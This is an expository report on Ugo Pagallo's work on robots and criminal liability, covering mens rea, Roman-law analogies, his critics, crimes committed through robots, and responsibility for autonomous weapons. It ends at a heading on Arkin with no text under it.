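# Ugo Pagallo on robots and criminal responsibility

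## Pagallo's question and the three legal roles of a robot

Ugo Pagallo is an Italian legal philosopher who studies who should be legally responsible for what robots and other artificial agents do. According to his *Curriculum Vitae*, he has been full professor of jurisprudence, the theory of law, at the University of Turin since 2000. He sits on the board of Nexa, a Turin research centre, which lists him as a member of the European Commission's expert group on liability and new technologies.

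Pagallo's main work on robots and criminal responsibility is *The Laws of Robots* (2013), which covers crimes, contracts and torts (wrongs for which a victim can sue) in turn. This report follows the part on crimes. The book grew out of several years of papers. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), Pagallo traced the series to a 2007 conference paper by Carson Reynolds and Masatoshi Ishikawa about imaginary machines that choose to commit crimes and carry them out. By November 2009 he had submitted an early version of his own argument, which appeared as *Killers, fridges, and slaves* (2011). In April 2010 he presented *The Human Master with a Modern Slave?* (2010), on what Roman slave law might teach the owners of robots, at a computer ethics conference in Tarragona. In *Robotrust and Legal Responsibility* (2010), he claimed that the law now holds people responsible, for the first time, for what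 an artificial system decides to do. This claim recurs in all his later work on the subject. *The Adventures of Picciotto Roboto* (2011) is devoted to criminal law, and its title character is a robot in the service of a gang.

### What a crime requires

Most crimes require both an *actus reus*, which is a forbidden act or result such as carrying off someone's property or causing a death, and a mental element, the *mens rea*. The *mens rea* is the intent, recklessness or negligence with which a person brings about the act or result. A diner who leaves a restaurant with a stranger's umbrella, sure that it is her own, has committed the *actus reus* of theft but is not guilty because she lacks the *mens rea*. Some lesser offences, many of them in traffic and food safety, need no mental element, but theft and murder do. A robot can carry off property or cause a death, so the dispute about robot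 criminals is mostly about the mental element. Lawyers ordinarily conclude that robots cannot meet this requirement because they lack intentions or consciousness.

Conviction leads to punishment, which differs from compensation. Compensation is meant to make good the victim's loss, and it hardly matters whether the offender, an employer or an insurer pays. But nobody can serve a prison sentence on the offender's behalf. Punishment also needs its own justification, usually retribution (the offender deserves it), special prevention (it stops this offender from reoffending) or general prevention (it deters other people).

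Under the principle of legality, nobody may be punished for conduct that no criminal law forbade at the time. This principle is part of European law under Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. Pagallo's example is a person who spies on others through a domestic robot. Most of us would call that wrong, but it is a crime only if an explicit criminal rule covers it. This issue arises more often with new technology than with old. A civil judge who finds no rule about robots can reason from the nearest analogy, as German jurists did for automatic machines in the 1890s, but a criminal court in the continental tradition may not extend an offence by analogy against the accused. Legislatures must first change the law, as they did in the early 1990s when they created computer crimes.

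### The nine-cell grid

Pagallo classifies the problem in two ways. The first is by the legal standing a robot might have. A *legal person* has rights and duties, as a human being or a company does. A *proper agent* can create rights and obligations in civil law, for example by making a contract, without being a legal person. A *source of responsibility* has neither kind of standing, and its behaviour makes somebody else liable.

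Pagallo argues that something can make binding contracts without being a legal person. He points out that the European Union existed for almost two decades without legal personality, and that Roman slaves did business without being persons in law. He complains that politicians and scholars keep confusing the ability to make contracts with legal personhood. When the European Parliament suggested in February 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons", he could not tell which of the two it meant.

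The other direction is the condition under which anyone answers for the harm. Pagallo uses *immunity* broadly, for every case in which the law excludes liability in advance. That takes in special protections, such as those for soldiers under the laws of war, and also the plain absence of any criminal rule. Under *strict liability* a person answers regardless of intent or care, as a newspaper's owner may have to pay for damage that employees cause. The remaining condition is *fault*, meaning intentional wrongdoing or negligence. Crossing the roles with the conditions gives the grid in *The Laws of Robots*, with Pagallo's own labels ("UD" stands for unjust damages):

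| Role of the robot | Immunity | Strict liability | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person | I-1: protections such as the principle of legality cover the robot itself | SL-1: the robot answers in its own right, without fault | UD-1: the law protects the robot against harm by others, including the state |
| Proper agent | I-2: exemptions in civil law, such as safe-harbour clauses, cover the robot | SL-2: the robot answers for its dealings, whatever its intentions | UD-2: the law protects the robot agent against unjust damage |
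| Source of responsibility | I-3: people and companies escape liability for harm by a robot | SL-3: designers, makers and users answer without fault | UD-3: people answer for their own negligence or intentional wrongdoing |

In I-1, robots are legal persons, and no court could convict a robot for conduct that was not yet a crime when it acted. In SL-2, a trading robot that agrees to a ruinous price owes that price, whether or not anyone was careless. I-3 matters most for criminal law. It covers cases where someone does harm by means of a robot and no criminal rule applies to them, perhaps because the laws of war shield a commander or because no legislator thought of it. Pagallo wants lawmakers to deal with I-3 before anything in the top row, and he thinks even a believer in what he calls "Robotic Liberation" could accept that order.

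In the grid's bottom row, the fault column covers people who are liable for harm they did through a robot, but in the two upper rows it covers robots as victims. The column therefore has no cell for a robot that is itself at fault, as a robot criminal would have to be. When Pagallo needs a label for a robot that a criminal court finds guilty, he uses SL-1, a strict liability cell, although guilt ordinarily requires a mental element. The grid is better at showing who might bear a loss than who is to blame.

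Pagallo drew it up to find out where lawyers would disagree. He takes the idea of a plain case from the English legal philosopher Herbert Hart. In a plain case, everyone agrees on how the general words of a rule apply. In a hard case, competent lawyers disagree about the meaning of a term, how the terms fit together in legal reasoning, or which principles count. Pagallo's example is a supermarket that bans pets. The ban plainly covers a customer's dog, but lawyers could disagree about whether it covers his snake. Hart thought that a hard case has no uniquely correct answer and that a judge should look for a reasonable compromise between the interests involved. His American critic Ronald Dworkin held that there is a right answer, the one that best fits and justifies the law as a whole. Pagallo does not choose between them at the outset, since either side must first know what the disagreement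 is about.

In Pagallo's view, most questions about robots are plain cases. The possible hard cases are the personhood of robots, their accountability in contract, and new kinds of human responsibility for the behaviour of others. A plain case can still have an unwelcome answer. If no criminal law covers what the accused did with a robot, lawyers agree that the accused goes free. They disagree when it is unclear whether an existing rule covers the conduct. This is presumably why Pagallo can treat immunity as a typical plain case but elsewhere expect disputes about the immunity of those who send robots into battle.

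### Robots that act

A robot that is a source of responsibility can resemble a hammer or a guard dog. If a hammer hurts someone, a court looks at the person who swung it. A guard dog moves by itself, and its owner may have to answer for something the owner neither did nor wanted. The publisher's summary of *The Laws of Robots* hides this difference by contrasting only tools with proper agents, and many readers will remember just that contrast. Pagallo's own wording can also mislead, since the book describes the bottom row of the grid as robots that are "simple tools, and not agents". His most distinctive claims belong to that row and concern machines that resemble the dog.

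*Killers, fridges, and slaves* compares the ways in which people can already escape liability for others. In some legal systems, parents are not liable if they prove that they could not have prevented what their child did. The owner of an animal has to prove that a chance event caused the harm. Someone who runs a dangerous activity may have to show that he took all appropriate measures against damage. These defences would not make sense for a simple tool such as a hammer, but Pagallo expects different robots to fall under different rules of this kind, so that one owner would be treated like a parent and another like a pet owner.

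The comparison rests on three features, which Pagallo takes from work on artificial moral agents by Allen, Varner and Zinser (2000). A robot is *interactive* if it responds to stimuli by changing its inner states, *autonomous* if it can also change those states without an outside stimulus, and *adaptable* if it can improve the rules by which the states change. For example, a program that trades in grain might revise its estimate of the market when a new price comes in (interactive), decide overnight to sell although no news has arrived (autonomous), and, after a month of losses, alter the rule by which it turns prices into orders (adaptable). None of these features requires consciousness, and Pagallo often quotes the philosopher Luciano Floridi's remark that robots can do their tasks well "even if they have the intelligence of a refrigerator".

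Two legal difficulties follow. A machine that learns from its surroundings and its own behaviour can surprise both its designers and its users, and it can also act on someone's behalf. Even an email filter that retrains itself every night would probably have these features, though responsibility for email filters is not a concern. The test identifies machines whose behaviour is more than the direct effect of a human command, but it does not determine how much harm that behaviour can do or who ought to bear it.

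### The robo-trader and the digital peculium

Pagallo's main example of a proper agent is the robo-trader, a program that negotiates and concludes deals for its owner. The owner may not know about a deal until it binds her, and she runs a real risk of ruin. Pagallo cites experiments by the University of Pennsylvania and the bank Lehman Brothers in which very simple trading programs behaved much like greedy human speculators. If owners were liable for every loss, without limit, many would not use such programs. Some economists regard that as a merit of strict liability because it reduces a risky activity, but Pagallo treats contracts as a question of how to share risk and would rather not deter people from using useful machines.

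Pagallo's remedy draws on Roman law, through a 2008 proposal by the lawyer Andrew Katz. Roman law treated slaves as things, yet some managed estates, ran banks and traded as merchants. A master could give such a slave a *peculium*, a sum of money or some property to do business with. The master still owned it, but was generally liable for the slave's dealings only up to its value, and people who traded with the slave knew that the fund backed his promises. A "digital peculium" would do the same for a robot. If an owner put 100,000 euros into the fund and the robot ran up debts of 150,000, the creditors would share the 100,000, and the owner would lose the fund but none of her other assets.

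Pagallo has never thought the parallel was exact. In the 2010 conference paper, he warned that Roman law was much more complex than robotics experts tend to suppose, and that the analogy encourages people to see robots as too human.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant, who oppose legal personality for robots, raise a more practical objection. They argue that people would use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that nobody can hold a robot to account once its funds run out. Pagallo replies that how to keep such agents accountable is an empirical question. He points to registers, insurance and the special zones where Japan tests robots under real conditions. His reply seems fair for traders, who can find out the size of a robot's fund beforehand and refuse to deal. It is weaker for pedestrians, who never agreed to any limit on what they could recover if a robot knocked them down. Pagallo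 had seen this problem in 2011, when he suggested adding compulsory insurance to the fund to cover harm outside contracts.

Pagallo says that lawyers have traditionally asked "Who pays?" about robots, and that the question changes its meaning from one field of law to another. In contract law, paying means handing over money, which a robot with a peculium can do. In criminal law, an offender "pays his debt to society" by being punished, but a court has to find him guilty first, and neither an insurer nor a fund can help with a conviction. The central warning of *The Laws of Robots* is that a robot with enough autonomy to produce effects in contract law arguably doesn't have enough to be brought before a judge and found guilty. The grain-trading program can bind its owner to a sale because the buyer needs to rely on the deal, whether or not the program meant anything by it. If the program were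 charged with fraud, its intent would be the main thing to prove.

Pagallo also objects to the reverse inference, that a machine unfit to be a legal person because it lacks self-awareness or human-like intentions cannot be an agent in contract either. In 2018 he advised dropping the idea of full personhood for the time being and trying out new forms of accountability in business law.

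## Why Pagallo says robots cannot yet be criminals

If a prosecutor did charge the grain-trading program with fraud, the case would fail for lack of *mens rea*, the mental element of the crime. At the start of his chapter on crimes, Pagallo argues that this element requires consciousness, free will and moral autonomy, meaning the capacity to tell right from wrong and act accordingly. He holds that robots lack all three.

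Pagallo reaches the same conclusion by considering the usual purposes of punishment. A robot cannot fear a penalty or deserve to suffer, and an engineer who rewrites its code is repairing it rather than reforming it. The chapter's epigraph, from Dostoevsky's *Crime and Punishment*, is about an offender whose conscience makes him suffer, which "will be the punishment as well as the prison". A machine without a conscience would not suffer in this way, and prison would mean nothing to it.

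Pagallo's argument depends mostly on the claim that *mens rea* requires consciousness and free will, and this is the claim his opponents attack. Criminal codes seldom mention consciousness, and judges do not begin trials by asking whether the accused has free will. Lawyers take both for granted because every defendant so far has been a human being or an organisation run by human beings.

Pagallo argues that robots cannot yet be criminals because existing machines are not self-conscious, have no human-like intentions and do not suffer. This is a claim about the state of technology, and new evidence could overturn it. He does not claim that a guilty robot is inconceivable. In 2018 he accepted the American legal scholar Lawrence Solum's 1992 argument that nobody can rule out legal personhood for AI on conceptual grounds alone.

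### Treating a robot as if it had intentions

People often talk about machines as if they had minds, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. A chess player facing a computer does best to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules, because this predicts its moves far better than studying its circuits would. Pagallo distinguishes a weak, hypothetical version of the stance, in which we treat a robot as if it had beliefs and aims because doing so is useful, from a strong, ontological version, in which we believe that it really has them. The weak version is enough for doing business with a trading program, but a guilty verdict requires the strong one because such a verdict is partly a claim about the defendant's mind.

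Pagallo applies the distinction to the Robot Kleptomaniac, an imaginary machine from Reynolds and Ishikawa's 2007 paper that robs convenience stores for batteries to recharge itself. The weak stance easily explains the robberies by saying that the robot wants batteries and believes the store has some. In law, though, the robot only performs the act, and any guilty mind belongs to whoever built it to steal or sent it out to steal.

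Robbie CX30 is an industrial robot in Richard Epstein's *The Case of the Killer Robot* (1997), a fictional case for teaching computer ethics. When Robbie kills its operator, the prosecutor charges the programmer with manslaughter, and nobody in the story thinks of charging the robot.

Robbie fits Pagallo's argument better than the Kleptomaniac does. Reynolds and Ishikawa stipulated that the Kleptomaniac has free will and chooses its own goals. If it did, there might be no human thief behind it, and the robot would be the obvious suspect. Pagallo can fairly answer that no such machine exists, but then the example shows how the law works now and gives no reason to keep it.

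In his 2011 paper on Picciotto Roboto, Pagallo considered a hypothetical machine, described by the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, that has beliefs about its own actions and can give reasons for them. He thought that an artificial guilty mind would change the meaning of words such as "stealing" and "assaulting". He still held this view in 2018, when he added that the legal meaning of "person", "dignity" and "crimes of intent" would change as well, and that nobody knows where this would lead. This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the robot would be innocent.

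### Stopping a robot without convicting it

A robot can be dangerous even if it cannot be guilty, and Pagallo draws here on the distinction between moral accountability and responsibility that the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders made in 2004. An agent is accountable if it is the source of a good or bad act, and responsible only if it also deserves praise or blame. A dog that bites a child is accountable, so its owner muzzles it, but it does not deserve blame. Floridi and Sanders listed measures for artificial agents that require only accountability: engineers can monitor and modify the agent, disconnect it from the network, or delete it without a backup.

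The law can deal with a harmful robot without putting it on trial. Pagallo recalls the animal trials of medieval Europe as a warning of what happens when lawyers lose sight of the distinction between causing harm and being criminally responsible for it. Courts tried pigs that had killed children and hanged some of them, although the pigs could not understand the charges.

Hanging a convicted pig differs legally from deleting a dangerous program, even if the pig and the program meet much the same end. A conviction must satisfy the principle of legality and a standard of proof, and it must respect the defendant's rights. It also expresses blame. Deleting a program requires only a finding that it is dangerous, and only its owner has grounds to object.

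### Hallevy, and Chopra and White

Pagallo's most direct opponent is Gabriel Hallevy, a criminal lawyer at Ono Academic College in Israel. *Machina Sapiens Criminalis*, a Bar News article for barristers in New South Wales, describes his work as among the more influential in the field and sets out his three models of criminal liability. Two of them, perpetration by another and natural-probable-consequence liability, make the people behind the machine liable, while the other makes the AI system itself liable.

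Hallevy argues that an offence is a list of elements, and that whoever meets every element is liable, whether human, company or machine. In his account, awareness means taking in facts and forming a picture of them, which a robot with cameras and a processor can do. Intent means having an aim and acting towards it. The law does not require a murderer to be capable of love or remorse, so he argues that it cannot require this of a robot. In a 2015 book he wrote that "evil is not part of the components of criminal liability". He also proposed equivalent penalties for robots, with deletion replacing execution and a period out of service replacing prison.

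Pagallo called the idea of aware robots fit for retribution, rehabilitation and even the death penalty "simply non-sense". He also joked that a truly intelligent robot lawyer might disagree with Hallevy about evil and follow natural law, the tradition that ties law to morality. This is a poor rebuttal, because Hallevy's claim is about what the definitions of offences require today, and Pagallo does not point to a definition that mentions consciousness.

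Pagallo has a better answer in the principle of legality. Legislators wrote those definitions for human beings and, in some countries, for companies. If a criminal court may not extend an offence by analogy, it could not add robots to the possible offenders, however many elements of the offence they met. But this argument only postpones the dispute until a legislature takes it up.

Samir Chopra and Laurence White make a more cautious case in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011). They argue that an artificial agent would have a strong claim to legal personality if attributing beliefs and goals to it were the best way to explain what it does, though they do not say that present-day programs are persons. For them the intentional stance can support legal personality without any proof of an inner life, so a machine that satisfies Pagallo's weak stance would have a much stronger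 claim than he allows. They also worry that artificial agents who work for others without being persons would recall the debates over slavery. Pagallo replied that usefulness in business is no ground for personhood, and that anyone who wants robots to be persons must first show that robots have the qualities for which the law protects human beings.

### The comparison with companies

Many legal systems convict companies, although a company has no consciousness, cannot suffer and has no will apart from that of the people who run it. If guilt required these things, every such conviction would be a mistake.

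Pagallo discussed companies in both of his 2018 articles, mainly as a model for giving robots standing in civil law. *Vital, Sophia, and Co* said that European companies cannot be criminally responsible, so personhood on the company model would be a Pyrrhic victory for the friends of robots. *Apples, oranges, robots* made the same claim about the whole civil law tradition, the family of legal systems of continental Europe. Pagallo added there that most of the debate about AI in criminal law concerns what human beings, such as military commanders, must answer for, rather than the personhood of machines.

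The claim about companies is too sweeping. In a chapter in Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, the German criminal lawyer Thomas Weigend describes an Austrian statute that makes a company criminally liable if a manager commits an offence on its behalf, or if an employee does so and proper care by the management could have prevented it. Germany fits Pagallo's description better, since a draft law on corporate sanctions failed there in 2021. Pagallo's own two articles are also hard to reconcile with the claim. Both mention doctrines that some legal systems use to establish the "autonomous criminal liability" of companies. These include one that adds together what different employees knew and another that bases liability on a culpable corporate culture. Under such doctrines, a court can blame the organisation even if no single employee had the whole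 guilty mind.

Weigend has a better reply to the comparison with companies. A company decides through its managers, who can make free choices. The threat of a fine can deter them, and they can compensate victims and change how the firm works. A robot has no such people. Engineers can reprogram or retrain it, but it cannot connect a penalty with something it did earlier, which retribution would require. Weigend concludes that punishing robots is at present neither coherent nor practicable. He also doubts that legislators had a consistent theory when they made companies punishable, and thinks they did it because it helps to prevent crime. On his account, the law makes an exception for companies for practical reasons, and an exception for robots would need practical reasons of its own.

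The opening chapter of the same volume calls the objection from personal guilt "at best a weak argument", since criminal law has changed before and can change again. It asks which functions a trial would still serve if the defendant were a robot. Deterrence probably would not be one of them, because a robot has no greed or temper for a threat to restrain. But a court also uses a verdict to tell victims that they suffered a wrong and not just bad luck, and this message might not depend on the defendant's feelings. The chapter admits that the public might find such a trial pointless, or even a travesty. It also suggests starting, in countries that have them, with regulatory offences of strict liability, to which Pagallo's argument from *mens rea* does not apply.

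Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder, whose work Weigend discusses, go further and argue that free will is something society attributes to people. The law could attribute it to robots too, they say, once people come to expect robots to obey norms and feel let down when they do not. Weigend grants that nobody can disprove such a prediction. He also cites research in which a fairly large share of the public supported punishing robots, although many knew that punishment would not serve its usual purposes.

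### Lagioia and Sartor's test

Two Italian legal scholars, Lagioia and Sartor (2019), have examined Pagallo's premises in the most detail. In *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, they asked whether a machine could meet each requirement of guilt.

Robots can already carry out the *actus reus*, the physical act of a crime. In November 2014 a group of artists set a program called the Random Darknet Shopper to make one random purchase a week on an illicit online market, with a budget of 100 dollars in Bitcoin. Its purchases included fake designer jeans, a set of fire-brigade master keys and ten ecstasy pills, and the artists showed the goods at an exhibition in Switzerland. The public prosecutor in St Gallen seized the program and the pills. Three months later he dropped the case and returned the program, reasoning that the public interest in the questions the artwork raised justified exhibiting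 the drugs. The program had carried out a drug purchase, but it picked its goods at random, so it could hardly have intended to buy drugs.

Other programs come closer to intent. Lagioia and Sartor borrow the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of intention as commitment to a plan, which computer scientists have built into belief-desire-intention systems. Such a system keeps a store of information, a set of goals and a library of plans. On this account, it intends something once it has selected a plan. If a user tells it to spend 15 minutes looking for the cheapest copy of a piece of music, it ends the search believing that a certain seller has the best price and intending to buy from that seller. By the same reasoning, a medical robot that knew a patient was allergic to a drug and gave it anyway, to save the cost of treatment, would have killed the patient intentionally.

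Lagioia and Sartor's view falls between Pagallo's two stances. They look for states inside the machine that guide its behaviour, so they treat talk of such states as more than a useful way of speaking. But they leave open whether the machine experiences anything.

Criminal responsibility requires a defendant who has moral autonomy, in the sense that he can respond to reasons, and Lagioia and Sartor ask whether fear of a penalty is a sufficient reason. They compare AI systems to partial psychopaths, who know the rules and can calculate the consequences of breaking them but feel nothing for their victims. Courts generally hold such people responsible. Some scholars would excuse them, arguing that blaming a person for what he cannot understand violates his rights, but Lagioia and Sartor reply that this protection does not extend to machines without rights. They conclude that an AI system would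 not need moral feelings to be criminally responsible. The comparison seriously weakens Pagallo's premise about moral autonomy, but it weakens his premise about consciousness much less, since a psychopath is conscious and does not want to go to prison.

Even a machine with the right capacities would not be criminally liable unless a legislature imposed duties on it under criminal law. Those duties would make it a legal person in a very thin sense, perhaps with no rights at all. Lagioia and Sartor point out that slaves were in a similar position in late Roman law, where they had to obey the criminal law. Pagallo's favourite analogy compares robots to Roman slaves, who could trade without being full persons. Those slaves could also commit crimes, so Roman law does not support letting robots trade while exempting them from criminal liability. Slaves differed from robots, however, in being humans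 with human minds.

Lagioia and Sartor imagine a trading system that tries to make as much money as it can. A court could deter it from fraud by fining it or banning it from a market, provided the expected penalty exceeded the expected gain. But the state could get the same result by fining the owner, who would deduct the fine from the money the system is trying to maximise. Punishing the machine would add nothing, and they call the idea "unneeded, outlandish, and merely speculative under the present circumstances". Their practical advice is almost the same as Pagallo's, though they reject much of his reasoning.

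### What today's AI agents change

AI agents now plan and carry out long tasks, change the plan when a step fails and explain their choices in words. This challenges Pagallo's premise that robots have no human-like intentions, which was easy to defend in 2018, more than it challenges his other premises. If intending something means committing to a plan and adjusting one's conduct to it, many of these agents have intentions, and their goals are far more complicated than buying a piece of music.

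Robots' abilities do not settle whether they are conscious or have free will, and much depends on what those words mean. Pagallo quotes the computer scientist Storrs Hall, who says a robot is conscious "to the extent that it summarizes its actions in a unitary narrative". Hall thinks it has free will to the extent that it uses this narrative to weigh its future acts. An agent that keeps a record of its work and consults it before the next step comes close to meeting both definitions. Anyone who thinks consciousness involves feeling something will object that Hall is defining something else.

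Proving intent may even have become harder. An expert can read the plans stored in a belief-desire-intention system, but an agent built on a large neural network has no such readable store of plans. Lagioia and Sartor foresaw this difficulty and warned that a system might misreport its own states. A court might instead have to presume, as criminal law already does with people, that whoever acts with full awareness intends the likely results.

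Governments have not moved towards making robots defendants. The European Commission left the Parliament's "electronic persons" out of its 2021 proposal for an AI Act. In July 2025 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises on law reform, published a discussion paper that raised legal personality for AI as one possible answer to gaps in liability but did not recommend it. Pagallo had preferred practical experiments for the time being, because nobody can foresee how our ideas of consciousness and moral agency will have to change.

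Pagallo gives crimes against robots even lower priority. Someone who smashes a robot may already be guilty of damaging its owner's property, and a separate offence against the robot would make sense only if it had interests of its own. New technology could still raise unusual cases. For example, the opening chapter in Gless and Whalen-Bridge discusses whether the German offence of secretly recording a person's words could ever cover a robot's words. Pagallo considers the use of robots on the battlefield urgent and thinks these other questions can wait.

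## Crimes people commit through robots, and robots in war

When Pagallo writes about criminal robots, he mostly means robots that work for human criminals. His model comes from *Robotic Thugs* (2007), in which Reynolds and Ishikawa imagined a gang that uses robot security guards because they are less likely than human guards to inform on the gang or steal some of its goods. They called the robot Picciotto Roboto, after the lowest rank of the Sicilian Mafia. A Japanese firm was already marketing a guard robot in 2005, so the gang would only have to buy one.

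Reynolds and Ishikawa compared the robot to a dog in a dogfight, where we blame the owner rather than the dog, and to a factory that makes illegal goods. They thought the police should not arrest such a robot, but might impound and auction it. Pagallo imagined the robot guard as an accessory to a bank robbery and asked which of the people around it a court should convict. The answer depends on what each person intended and whether the robot did what they intended.

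### A robot built for robbery

Suppose a gang wants to rob a jeweller's shop. An engineer builds the gang a guard robot that can force shutters, threaten the staff and carry off the stock, and that is useful for nothing else. If the engineer knew the plan, he is as guilty as the gang. It is harder to judge him if he says he only sold a machine and never asked what it was for.

Pagallo borrows a test for this situation from two copyright cases in the US Supreme Court. In *Sony* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder because its customers copied television programmes. The court held, by five votes to four, that selling a copying machine does not make the seller liable for what buyers do with it if the machine is capable of substantial lawful uses. Recording a programme to watch later was one such use.

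*Grokster* (2005) concerned companies that gave away file-sharing software. The software also had lawful uses, but the court held unanimously that a company is liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement. As evidence of that aim, it noted that the companies had courted users of Napster, an earlier service notorious for infringement, that they had not tried to filter out copyrighted works, and that they earned more from advertising the more people used the software.

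The two cases suggest that a court should first ask whether a robot has substantial lawful uses. If it has none, suspicion falls on its designers. If it does have such uses, suspicion falls on whoever misused it, unless the seller encouraged the misuse.

The test applies only partly to criminal law. It protects manufacturers well, since a firm that sells ordinary guard robots should not become an accomplice to robbery because one buyer is a gangster. But it is a weaker ground for conviction. The court in *Grokster* saw no injustice in presuming a bad purpose when a product is useful only for infringement, and that may be fair in a civil case about money. In a criminal case, the prosecutor still has to prove what the engineer knew or intended, although the robot's design can be strong evidence of it.

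If the police find the robot in the workshop before anyone has used it, the engineer has not robbed anybody. An agreement with the gang would be a conspiracy in many countries, but under the principle of legality, an engineer who worked alone might have committed no crime unless a statute specifically forbids making such a device. Some statutes do this for other tools. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime (2001) requires its members to punish people who make or sell programs designed primarily for certain computer crimes, if they intend somebody to use them that way. That rule resembles the *Sony* test, but it depends on the program's main purpose rather than only on whether lawful uses exist, and it separately requires intent.

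A robot is also much easier to repurpose than a video recorder. The arms and wheels that carry off jewellery could carry boxes in a warehouse, so almost any robot's body has lawful uses. A court would have to apply the test to the software, which a buyer can replace. Reynolds and Ishikawa's proposal to auction the gang's robot makes sense for a commercial model, but a machine that can only rob would need new software before anyone could responsibly sell it.

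### A lawful robot that someone orders to rob

Suppose the gang buys an ordinary guard robot from a reputable firm and orders it to rob the shop. The robot takes the jewellery, but the guilty mind belongs to the gang leader, who never entered the shop. Criminal law deals with this through perpetration by another, the rule that a person who commits a crime through an innocent agent is its perpetrator. The agent in the usual examples is human, such as a six-year-old whom a man sends to take a purse. The child is too young to be guilty, and the law treats the man as the thief.

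Pagallo accepts this part of Hallevy's scheme and considers the programmer, the manufacturer and the user as possible perpetrators. The court looks for the person who had the criminal intent and used the machine to carry it out, as Hallevy's discussion of unmanned vehicles shows. If a programmer writes the software so that the vehicle will run people down, the programmer is the perpetrator, not the owner who innocently switches it on. If the software is sound and the user orders the vehicle to run someone down, the user is the perpetrator. A manufacturer may be the perpetrator if the firm itself built in the harmful function.

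In the jewellery robbery, that person is the gang leader. The programmer and the manufacturer made a product for guarding shops, and its obeying a bad order does not mean they intended a robbery. A sales manager who supplied the robot knowing about the plan could be an accomplice.

A court may not need perpetration by another here. The rule exists because a child or a deceived adult is a person, so lawyers had to explain why someone else counts as the perpetrator of what that person did. If the robot is legally a thing, the gang leader has robbed the shop with a tool, and a court can convict him without the rule, just as it can convict a man who throws a stone. Hallevy himself compares a servant robot that attacks intruders on its master's orders to a dog that does the same. Under either approach, the user is convicted of the same crime as long as the robot does what the user wants, but the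 results can differ when it does something else.

### When the robot commits a different offence

Suppose finally that the gang orders the robot to rob the shop at night without hurting anyone. The robot cannot open the shutter, so it reverses to ram it and crushes a passer-by's leg. No robbery takes place, and nobody planned the injury.

Hallevy discusses a similar case, in which someone programs a robot to rob a bank and it kills a person who resists. He argues that the planner should answer for the killing under natural-probable-consequence liability, which makes people liable for an unplanned offence if it was a foreseeable result of the crime they planned. He thinks an ordinary negligence charge would be too mild because the planner, unlike a careless engineer, had already decided to commit a serious crime and chose to create the danger that came with it. This reasoning is easy to accept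 for the crushed leg, since anyone who sends a heavy machine to break into a building should expect that it might hit somebody.

However, lawyers developed the rule for human accomplices, and several legal systems have since narrowed it. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court held that a person's foresight that a companion may commit a further crime is only evidence that he intended to help or encourage it, and is not enough by itself to make him guilty of it. California largely abolished the rule for murder in 2018.

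In Italian law, in which Pagallo works, it matters whether the robot is an accomplice or a tool. Under Article 116 of the penal code, a participant in a crime can be liable for a different offence that another participant commits, with a lower sentence if that offence is more serious than the one he wanted. Under Article 83, an offender who causes an unintended result by himself, for example through a mistake in using his tools, is liable for negligence if the law punishes causing that result negligently. Since a robot cannot legally be a participant, Article 83 seems to fit the crushed leg better. The gang leader would then be punishable for negligently causing an injury, along with any attempted robbery.

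### Why these are mostly plain cases

Pagallo regards most crimes committed through robots as plain cases because lawyers need no new theory to see that a gang leader who uses a robot to commit robbery is guilty. The robot replaces a crowbar or a henchman, and the crime is still robbery. Lawyers may disagree over how severely to punish an unplanned injury, but they already disagreed about this when the accomplices were human.

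It can still be difficult to find the culprit. Pagallo's example is the Robot Falsifier, which he says is no longer imaginary. In the mid-1990s, an art project called Legal Tender let people operate a robot over the internet and alter supposedly genuine US banknotes. A police officer who seized that robot would have had the machine and the damaged notes, but not the person who gave the command, who might have been in another country. This is a problem of evidence, because lawyers may have nobody to charge even when they agree on the rule.

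Guilt is harder to prove when the robot also has lawful uses. A guard robot near a jeweller's shop attracts less suspicion than a person carrying a crowbar at midnight. If the robot also learns from its surroundings, the gang leader can claim that it misunderstood a lawful order, and the prosecution has to reconstruct what he told it. Pagallo argued in 2011 that even Picciotto Robotos affect basic legal notions such as foreseeability and causation. His point is much stronger when nobody behind the robot wanted any harm than when a gang has ordered a robbery.

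### Robot soldiers and the question of who answers

An army that sends an autonomous weapon into battle also acts through a robot, but the people behind it may be acting lawfully. The laws of war protect soldiers from prosecution for murder when they kill enemy fighters, but not when they deliberately kill civilians or troops who have surrendered. *The Laws of Robots* treats the immunity of military and political authorities for using robots in battle as a hard case. Lawyers and governments disagree even about whether anyone should build a machine that selects and kills people by itself.

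The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that nobody could fairly be held responsible for a war crime committed by an autonomous weapon. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signaled that they want to surrender. A court could try a human pilot who did this for a war crime. For the machine's act, Sparrow considered blaming the programmers, the commanding officer or the machine itself. The programmers may have warned that the system would learn and make choices they could not predict, so blaming them for those choices would be unfair. The officer ordered the mission but did not control the machine's choice of targets. The machine cannot suffer punishment. Sparrow held that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

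Pagallo replies that military commanders and political authorities remain responsible whatever the robot "decides", because they choose to deploy it knowing that they cannot foresee everything it will do. Like the owner of a guard dog, they cannot excuse themselves by saying that they did not choose the target.

Pagallo's reply is more convincing about who ought to answer for such crimes than about who is liable under existing criminal law. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, a commander is responsible for crimes by forces under his control if he knew or should have known about them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. That rule applies only if a subordinate has committed a crime. Pagallo holds that a robot cannot commit one, so the commander may have no crime to answer for. A prosecutor could instead charge him with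 committing the war crime himself, through the robot. That should succeed if he sent the aircraft out to kill prisoners, and it might succeed in some countries if he knew that it could not recognise a surrender. It would probably fail if years of testing had given him good reason to trust the machine. Pagallo's reply therefore still leaves a gap in responsibility, though a narrower one than Sparrow thought.

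In October 2007, a semi-automatic cannon of the South African army malfunctioned, killing nine soldiers and wounding 14 others. Pagallo cites the accident as an example of the new cases in which courts will have to divide responsibility among designers, producers and users. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, warned that autonomous weapons might act in ways that another state interprets as an act of war, so a war could begin without any government having decided to start one.

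### Arkin's plan to program the laws of war

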